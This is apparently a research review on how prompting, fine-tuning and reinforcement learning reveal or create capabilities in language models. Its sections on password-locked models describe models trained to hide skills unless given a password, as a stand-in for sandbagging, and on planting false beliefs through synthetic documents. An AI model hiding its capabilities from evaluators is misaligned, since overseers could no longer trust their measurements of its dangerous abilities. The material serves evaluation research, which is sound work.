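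In their mathematical model, prompts much shorter than the task usually don't help, and very long ones usually make the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An evaluator who has tried many prompts without success therefore generally can't be sure that none would work.

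### Changing the answers in the examples

A tester can find out what examples contribute by changing only their answers. Suppose a model labels 50% of texts correctly without examples, 85% with correct examples and 83% with the same examples but shuffled answers. Nearly all the improvement then comes from having the examples, whether or not their answers are correct, so they have mostly revealed a skill. If shuffling the answers instead reduces the score to 52%, most of the improvement depends on the answers being correct.

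However, the content of the examples can affect recognition as well as learning. In the example about nationalities, replacing "German" with "physicist" would make the model expect the occupation task. The tester should therefore also increase the number of examples. If Pan and colleagues' findings hold for the model, recognition should soon stop improving while learning continues to improve. The tester can also replace the usual answers with invented words that follow a consistent rule, because the model can only get their meanings from the prompt. But as with reversed labels, learning new names for familiar categories does not show that the model has learned to tell the categories apart.

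Shuffled answers can also make a model fail at a task it can already do, because a model that learns well from its prompt may follow the wrong answers. The tester should therefore also try clear instructions with no examples. If these work as well as the correct examples, the model already had the skill, even if it fails with shuffled answers.

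## What does fine-tuning on a small dataset change?

A small fine-tuning dataset, like the examples in a few-shot prompt, can improve a model's answers to a wide range of questions that its examples do not cover. Many researchers conclude that the model must already have had the skill, because so few examples could not have contained it. We can call this the argument from sample efficiency.

*LIMA* (2023) first stated the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave an early version of the argument. If later training mainly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. The LIMA dataset has 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers all in the style of a helpful assistant. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the model trained on it was the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite *LIMA*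 as evidence that 1,000 examples can make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

The argument is more surprising for competition mathematics than for a new style, which is a modest change. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. The model then solved 50% of the problems in AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school competition. It solved 57% when they made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

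Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from the same model and used only 817 problems with solutions. For comparison, they also trained it on two much larger public datasets. The table shows the percentage of questions each version got right:

| Test | Before training | 817 LIMO examples | 114,000 OpenThoughts examples | 100,000 NuminaMath examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.5 |
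| MATH500 (competition problems) | 79.4 | 94.8 | 80.6 | 59.2 |
| CHMath (2024 Chinese school competition) | 27.3 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 11.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 48.0 | 66.7 | 42.9 | 25.8 |

The model improved on CHMath, a set of problems in Chinese, even though the 817 examples included no Chinese. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model already had latent reasoning abilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result.

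### The missing premise

In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. After training on a few examples, the model can do a wide range of tasks.
2. The examples contained too little information to teach all of this.
3. Therefore, the model already had the skill.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They show that the model must have had something useful before the training, but this could have been a set of related skills from which it quickly built a new one. If Clara had spoken fluent Italian, she might have needed only a few months of French lessons instead of two years, but she still would have spoken no French beforehand. The argument therefore also has to assume that the model did not generalise quickly from related skills, and people rarely state this assumption.

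This premise is sometimes false, as it was for the small models that learned to calculate with zero more quickly because they could already use English. To test it in a particular case, researchers need a control model that has the related skills but not the one in question.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, made such a control. They pretrained small models to write simple children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control model learned to write stories from data without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to estimate what percentage of their stories had one. Two of the models that had learned about twists in pretraining started from the same score as the control:

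| Training steps | Learned twists, model A | Learned twists, model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The models that had already learned about twists improved faster, as expected from the argument from sample efficiency. But the control also improved considerably in only 30 steps, and it eventually caught up. Improving faster than the control was therefore good evidence that a model had learned the skill before, but quick improvement alone would not have been. The exact figures are less reliable, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories.

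Kane and colleagues also use control models about the same size as the model they are testing. Some behaviours are harder to teach than others, so they divide a model's score after training a fraction of its parameters by its score after training all of them. If a model shows a behaviour in 30% of its answers after the restricted training and 60% after the full training, the ratio is 0.5. They then compare this ratio with the control's.

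### What the model and the examples each supplied

In their closest approach to a control, Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. They attribute the newer model's higher scores to its pretraining, which included better mathematical data. The examples were therefore not enough by themselves, but the comparison can't settle whether the newer model already had the skill or was only better prepared to learn it.

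The developer had also post-trained both models, as "Chat" and "Instruct" in their names indicate. The newer one may therefore have learned some of its reasoning during that training, from data that the figure of 817 doesn't include.

A common criticism of such results is that the models had already seen a great deal of similar material. Ye and colleagues agree and make this part of their explanation, noting that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, while Llama 2's entire training data came to 1.8 trillion. This prior exposure undermines the claim that a model can learn competition mathematics from 817 examples, but it makes it more likely that the training revealed an existing skill. It would be more damaging if the model had seen the test questions themselves, a risk Ye and colleagues tried to reduce by including recent exams such as CHMath.

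The examples may also have supplied more information than their number suggests. Ye and colleagues chose the 817 problems from tens of millions, and took many of the solutions from stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The s1 solutions came from Google's Gemini, and a later version used DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Such solutions are long. If each of the 817 ran to 5,000 tokens, at half a bit per token, the set would supply about 2 million bits, more than 3,000 times as much as 300 answers to a multiple-choice exam. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* argues that good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviours the model would not have produced by itself.

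In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the same 500 problems and varied the quality of the solutions. The best solutions explained each important step and included checks of the work, while the worst only listed a few steps. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME24 than models trained on the worst. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. A reasonable interpretation is that the model already had most of the mathematical knowledge and learned from the examples to work at greater length and check its answers. It is much less clear whether this habit was also latent in the model before fine-tuning.

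Training on style alone does not seem to be enough for mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did much better on school mathematics after training on 1,000 mathematical examples than after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. The same was true of questions that require combining several facts.

Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, which they think should not happen if the model already had the capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that very high scores can require far more information than good ones. In their tests, the smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best score on school mathematics only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

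Vergara-Browne and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained only a model's output layer. The model did not do well on school mathematics, so Chen and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on reasoning tasks is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial, since a model may store what it knows in a form that this layer cannot use directly.

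### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

We can be more confident about what fine-tuning revealed when researchers hid the capability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues tested their password-locked models on mathematics, programming, explaining mistakes in code, and the MMLU exam. On every task except MMLU, training on 512 good demonstrations was not much better than training on four.

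Demonstrations in one subject could also restore skills in another. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on only one of them. This usually restored performance on the other as fully as training on both would have, even when each subject had its own password. This meets the strict standard of withholding the whole skill from the fine-tuning data, since solutions to mathematics problems could hardly have taught the model to program.

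On two of the four tasks, a locked model scored slightly higher after training on a few of the weak model's answers. These answers were no better than the ones the locked model was already giving, so the training presumably weakened the lock.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which was better than the weak model but made many mistakes. The locked models did better than Llama 7B itself, but often much worse than they could with the password, however many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for evaluators testing for a skill that nobody can demonstrate well. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argue that this makes the results weaker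 evidence.

Good demonstrations can also be hard for a particular model to imitate. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, training on the reference explanations never fully restored the hidden performance. Training on explanations from the strong model, which the locked model had learned to imitate, came very close to restoring it fully.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on models whose capabilities were harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind, so an evaluator who relied on prompting would have wrongly concluded that those models could not program. Combining methods helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access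 to do it.

### Hidden capabilities and naturally latent ones

Capabilities that researchers hide on purpose are probably easier to recover than most naturally latent ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. In a model without this training, the ability may be less prominent and may depend on context in more complicated ways. They therefore think their results are better evidence about deliberate concealment than about ordinary failures to elicit a capability.

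In small models, the amount of data needed to recover a capability also depended on when it was hidden. Models that learned a task and its lock together from the start needed two to four times as much data as models that learned the task first and the lock later, though they still did not need many demonstrations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that researchers had trained to have some unusual property, such as believing false facts about baking. The difference between each model's activations and those of the original model usually revealed the subject of the training, even when both were processing unrelated web pages. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at working out the general purpose of the training as agents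 that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

None of these 33 models was password-locked. But if training on a narrow task leaves such obvious traces, purpose-built models may not store or hide a capability the way ordinary models do. The number of demonstrations a locked model needs to recover its capability is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate for other models.

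### An old skill under a thin wrapper

Jain and colleagues looked inside small models to find out why further training can restore a skill so quickly. They pretrained the models to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

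This seems to be what the models learned when they had seen very little counting of *b* in pretraining. They did well on strings that fitted the pattern and badly on others. When Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the units in the network, the models became better at counting *a* again and worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a *wrapper* because it changes the output while leaving the old calculation mostly intact.

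They then trained the models to count *a* again. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining relearned this in 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only *b* needed about 4,500 steps and larger changes to its weights. The old skill therefore helped a lot in some cases and fairly little in others.

Larger adjustments to the weights during fine-tuning could change the old calculation, especially when the data did not allow the shortcut of adding one. Some models also started out poor at counting *b* and improved. Jain and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning gave these models a new skill.

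Their definition also makes it easier for a capability to count as surviving fine-tuning. They say a model has a capability if a linear readout from any of its layers gives the right answers, even if the model never outputs them. Greenblatt and colleagues would say it has the capability only if a reasonable prompt could make it give those answers.

Later research on larger models mostly supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses what the model already has. According to Minder and colleagues, several studies show that fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers and strengthens existing circuits (groups of components that carry out a calculation together).

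*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests whether Llama-3.1-8B can judge how likely it is to be right, a skill that nobody had deliberately hidden. Before any fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence already matched the uncertainty in its answers better than chance. Instruction tuning and training a low-rank adapter each improved the match.

In one test, the model had to decide whether to answer a question or pass it on. Training on these decisions also made its statements of confidence more accurate, even though the training data contained none. After training, the activations behind these statements carried more information about the model's uncertainty. Changing the relevant activations altered the stated confidence but had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. The paper concludes that training connected an existing signal of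 uncertainty to the model's reports and decisions. The evidence is unusually good because the skill could be measured before training, but that also means the skill was already present in a weak form rather than completely hidden.

Results from image models suggest that fine-tuning can add more. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised six models' scores for understanding image categories above their pretrained level. On categories kept out of the training data, one form of training raised the score from about 13.9 to a peak between 15.6 and 17.7, but the gain did not last, so testing only the final model would have missed it. However, the paper counts any increase over the pretrained score as newly acquired capability, so it cannot rule out that some of this capability was already latent in the pretrained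 models.

### The chess skill that fine-tuning did not bring out

Experiments on chess with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models show why an evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees little improvement can be wrong to conclude that the model lacks the capability.

Carlini reported in *Playing chess with large language models* (September 2023) that the newly released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well, which had previously required a model designed specially for the game. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, its rating was about 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. The chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo, was much less reliable. About 5% to 25% of its moves were illegal, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.25% or less for the instruct version.

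*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes an attempt to improve the chat version's chess by fine-tuning it on good moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard chess notation, while others gave it one move at a time, as messages between the user and the model. After fine-tuning, the models given a single block made similar moves to one another, and they made far fewer illegal moves than those given separate messages. None of the fine-tuned models matched the instruct version's record of legal moves.

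The two formats contain the same information, and all the fine-tuning started from the same model. An evaluator who had tried only separate messages would therefore have underestimated how well the model could play. But the experiment does not show that fine-tuning could never have closed the gap. Commenters on the post suggested that more training might have closed it, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might have used too small an adapter.

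It is also unclear whether the chat version ever had the instruct version's full ability. Rauno reports several explanations that the blogger Dynomight proposed for such differences. One is that large base models can play chess but instruction tuning destroys the ability, and another is that the instruct version trained on more chess games. If the second is right, part of the gap came from the chat version's lack of skill.

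Dynomight later used better prompts to get a different model, GPT-4o, to play almost as well as the instruct version (Willison, 2024). The most useful changes were adding three examples and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. GPT-4o's earlier poor results were therefore largely a failure of elicitation.

Successful fine-tuning would not have shown whether GPT-3.5 already had the skill, either. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with supervised fine-tuning to play complete chess games at an Elo rating of 1788. A model might reach this level because it had learned chess in pretraining or because the fine-tuning data taught it.

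A failed attempt to bring out a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the method would probably have worked on a model that had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a latent capability, and that fine-tuning would appear to succeed 5% of the time even if the model lacked it. If fine-tuning brings out such capabilities 80% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 17%. If it works only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 42%. Evaluators can estimate this success rate by testing the method on models with capabilities they know to be hidden, although the estimate will probably be too high for naturally latent ones. They can also improve their chances of success by trying several formats, which would have made a large difference in the chess experiment.

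## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know?

Arbitrary facts make a cleaner test of fine-tuning than a skill such as chess, because general ability does not help anyone work out a stranger's birth date. As with the Gene Ontology identifiers, a model that states the date after fine-tuning only on other facts almost certainly learned it in pretraining. If the model could not give the date before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data contained it, then fine-tuning very probably conferred the knowledge.

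### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

One wrong answer does not show that a model never learned a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore asked a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, each of their questions many times. A typical question was "Where is Benedict located?" They put it into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to sort the facts into four groups:

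| Group | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

A fact counts as unknown only if none of the model's 170 answers is right. The weakly known facts are good examples of latent knowledge, because the model can produce them but usually doesn't.

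Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on some facts and tested it on others. Whichever facts they trained it on, it got at most 3.2% of the unknown test facts right, compared with up to 17.2% of the weakly known ones. So fine-tuning revealed almost none of the facts that the model had failed to produce in 170 attempts.

How much existing knowledge the training revealed depended on the examples. A model trained only on highly known facts got 60.1% of the maybe-known test facts right, while one trained only on maybe-known facts got 69.9%. Both did about equally well on the highly known test facts. None of the test facts were in the training data, so the second model's higher score came from better recall of facts it had partly learned before fine-tuning, not from learning new ones.

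### The cost of learning new facts

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half of the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known training facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

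Training only on unknown facts did more damage. At its best point, a model trained this way got 95.6% of the highly known test facts right, but after 50 passes it got only 55.8%. A model trained for as long on highly known facts stayed above 98%, so the loss came from learning the new facts rather than from the length of training.

Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a formula fitted to all their training runs:

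accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the dataset. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4 percentage points, which is close to the drop they observed. They found a similar but smaller effect on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

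Training the model to answer "I don't know" to the unknown questions prevented most of this damage. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with when it always answered, its correct answers fell from 43% of all test questions to about 36%, and its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

### Guessing and interference

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can make it answer questions about other facts incorrectly. A common explanation is that the training teaches the model to answer without knowledge. If it is repeatedly rewarded for stating facts it has no basis for, it learns to produce something that sounds like a fact whether or not it has one.

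In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest that when a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among unfamiliar questions. They call the model's answer a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. On familiar test questions, the model tended to predict the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached the same split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

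The same thing happened with open questions. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave this reply more often the less familiar a test question was. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model's use of the reply no longer depended on familiarity. In reinforcement learning, the rewards determined the model's blind guess. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess when declining to answer lost 3 points, and to decline when declining lost no points.

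These experiments explain what a model does when it lacks the answer, but they explain less well why it loses answers it had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other well-known facts first rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy finished at about 96%.

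Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about imaginary places, some with names like those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The damage grew sharply with the number of realistic names, while even a million facts about random codes did almost none. If the damage came from the model learning to answer without knowledge, or from running out of storage, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. Storage was also an unlikely explanation because, at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, a model this size could hold about 3 billion bits, far more than 8,000 short facts need.

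Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may give wrong answers about Milan. This makes a habit of guessing a less likely explanation for the loss of old facts. It does not contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because those concern questions the model could not answer in the first place.

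The loss is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of a copy saved early in training. The model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% of the old ones. An evaluator could perhaps use this second method to reveal what a model knows with little risk of teaching it the answers, though the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

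### Facts that are stored but out of reach

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a fact that the weights contain. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in an earlier part of their project by pretraining small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with the same questions about the other half. The models could learn the question format from fine-tuning, but they had to get those answers from pretraining.

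When each person had one biography, the models learned the text almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. Varying the biographies made a very large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and order | 96.6% |

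Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When each person had a single biography, a probe reading the model's activations just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time. The probe succeeded only after the model had read almost all the text before the employer. The model had associated the employer with the whole passage, but a question contains only the name. When each person had five varied biographies, the probe could identify nearly every fact from the name alone.

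Larger models, more pretraining and other fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. An evaluator who fine-tuned such a model and got wrong answers would be mistaken to conclude that it had never learned the facts, because the exact opening of the biography could still prompt the model to produce them. This prompt is reasonable by Greenblatt and colleagues' rule, since it does not contain the answer, but only someone who had the original text could write it.

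Large commercial models have a milder form of the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

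The gap looks larger because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. Still, letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not otherwise know. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that are otherwise effectively unreachable, even though these facts don't need to be worked out step by step. Writing down related facts seems to help the model recall the answer, but if it invents one of them, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at this kind of recall.

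### Measuring hidden knowledge

Some facts may be detectable inside a model that almost never states them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every plausible wrong one. The score, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. They calculate K from the model's outputs, using either the probability it gives each answer or the probability that it calls the answer true when asked. They also calculate K from a linear probe of its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any output-based method.

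One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's answer probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, its judgements of whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

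The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe could not have learned these facts from its own training, because it was trained on answers to different questions. This makes it more convincing than a probe for parts of speech, which can memorise the label of every word. But recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. When the right answer was missing from the list, the researchers had to add it by hand. If the list is short, a probe can also put the right answer first by luck. Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised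 accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%, though it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

Such a model can state the fact by Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability, but perhaps not by Greenblatt and colleagues' stricter one.

### Implanting a false fact

If a model states a false fact that nobody believed before the experiment, the experimenters must have taught it that fact. They usually do this by synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model generates thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other texts written as if the false fact were true, and the experimenters train another model on them. For each fact, such as a piece of bad advice on baking a cake, Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total.

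Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such facts. For example, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. To find out whether the model drew conclusions from this, they had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns.

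Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted facts in these tasks and defended them when challenged. Models given the same facts in a prompt also used them, but often gave them up when challenged. Editing the weights linked to a fact worked badly throughout.

The documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

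The tests of reasoning are less demanding than they look, because the documents described a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. A model that knows the safety rules for a bakery that bakes at 450°F may have read about them in the documents instead of inferring them. The estimates are better evidence of reasoning because they are often several steps removed from the fact, but the documents could have covered some of those steps too.

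Implanting facts also makes models worse at telling real things from invented ones, according to Sutradhar and Roger (2026) in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a short statement of its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The training gave the model a general tendency to treat marked statements as true, but each new fact still came from the prompt. When challenged, the model also gave up the new facts more easily than models trained on documents about those facts.

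### Does it matter when a model learned a fact?

To compare implanted facts with ordinary knowledge, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the implanted facts. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible ones dated before then. The model may not have disbelieved even the facts this probe detected, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of these instead.

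So a fact conferred by fine-tuning can be hard to distinguish from one learned in pretraining, in both how the model uses it and how it represents it, if the fact fits with what the model has already learned. This is not very surprising, since both stages put facts into the weights by training on text. The variety of the text seems to matter more than the stage of training. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped implanted facts spread into other tasks, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies made facts easier to retrieve. Fine-tuning on a few bare questions and answers may well confer a fact that the model can repeat but seldom uses.

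So "conferred" describes how a model got a fact, not a special kind of knowledge. Without the original model or the fine-tuning data, an evaluator may be unable to tell which of the fine-tuned model's facts are new.

### From facts to skills

The test is less clear-cut for facts that a model can derive. In the invented biographies, a person's place of work depended on their employer, so a model that knew where each company was based could infer where the person worked. Calderon and colleagues use a separate category for facts that a model has apparently not encoded but gets right after reasoning, perhaps by combining other facts or making an educated guess.

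Most skills are like this. A model that can add has never seen most of the sums it gets right, so we cannot ask whether a particular answer was already stored. The sorting procedure is also harder to interpret for skills. A model that fails to give a birth date in 170 attempts probably has no usable record of the date, but one that fails to solve a difficult problem in as many attempts may still have every step of the solution and only rarely put them together.

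The finding that models learn unknown facts slowly doesn't apply to skills either. Learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate the next, so it has to learn each fact separately. A skill may depend on a single rule, so fast learning is weaker evidence of earlier knowledge for a skill than for a list of arbitrary facts.

The gap between storing and retrieving probably applies to abilities too, since the password-locked models had abilities that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Many practical tasks need both arbitrary facts and abilities. Repairing a machine, for instance, requires knowing its part numbers and settings and being able to diagnose a fault. An evaluator could test which part numbers the model knows before any training, but would need a control model to judge whether fine-tuning had revealed the ability to diagnose faults or taught it.

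## Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning abilities?

Supervised fine-tuning can give a model facts or solutions it never had, because the training data contain them. Reinforcement learning gives the model only scores for its own answers, so the source of any new ability is less obvious.

For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

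GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

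Reinforcement learning only rewards correct answers that the model samples, which is the basic reason to expect it to reveal abilities rather than confer them. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. If it does so once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will. In an example from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model has to apply four operations in turn to a string of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. When the model first had supervised training on such problems, accuracy rose to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

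But this argument considers each question separately, and a model uses the same weights for all of them. Success on easier questions could change the weights so that the model can solve harder ones. Reinforcement learning has also clearly created abilities in games. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can start with random moves, because one side wins every game and that win can be rewarded. A language model gets no such reward on a hard problem it cannot solve.

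### Counting problems solved in many attempts

To find out whether training has extended what a model can do, researchers often count a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's pass@k on a test is its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

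A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the original model solves each of them in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | 54% |
| pass@16 | 28% | 60% |
| pass@256 | 99% | 60% |

Most users would prefer the trained model, although it can no longer solve four problems that the original could.

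Pass@k is a weak measure of capability because guessing can raise the score. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, random guessing would score about 64%. A low score can also mislead, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time. With a large enough k, every model would solve every problem, even UNIFORM, which picks its tokens at random.

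### Original models that catch up

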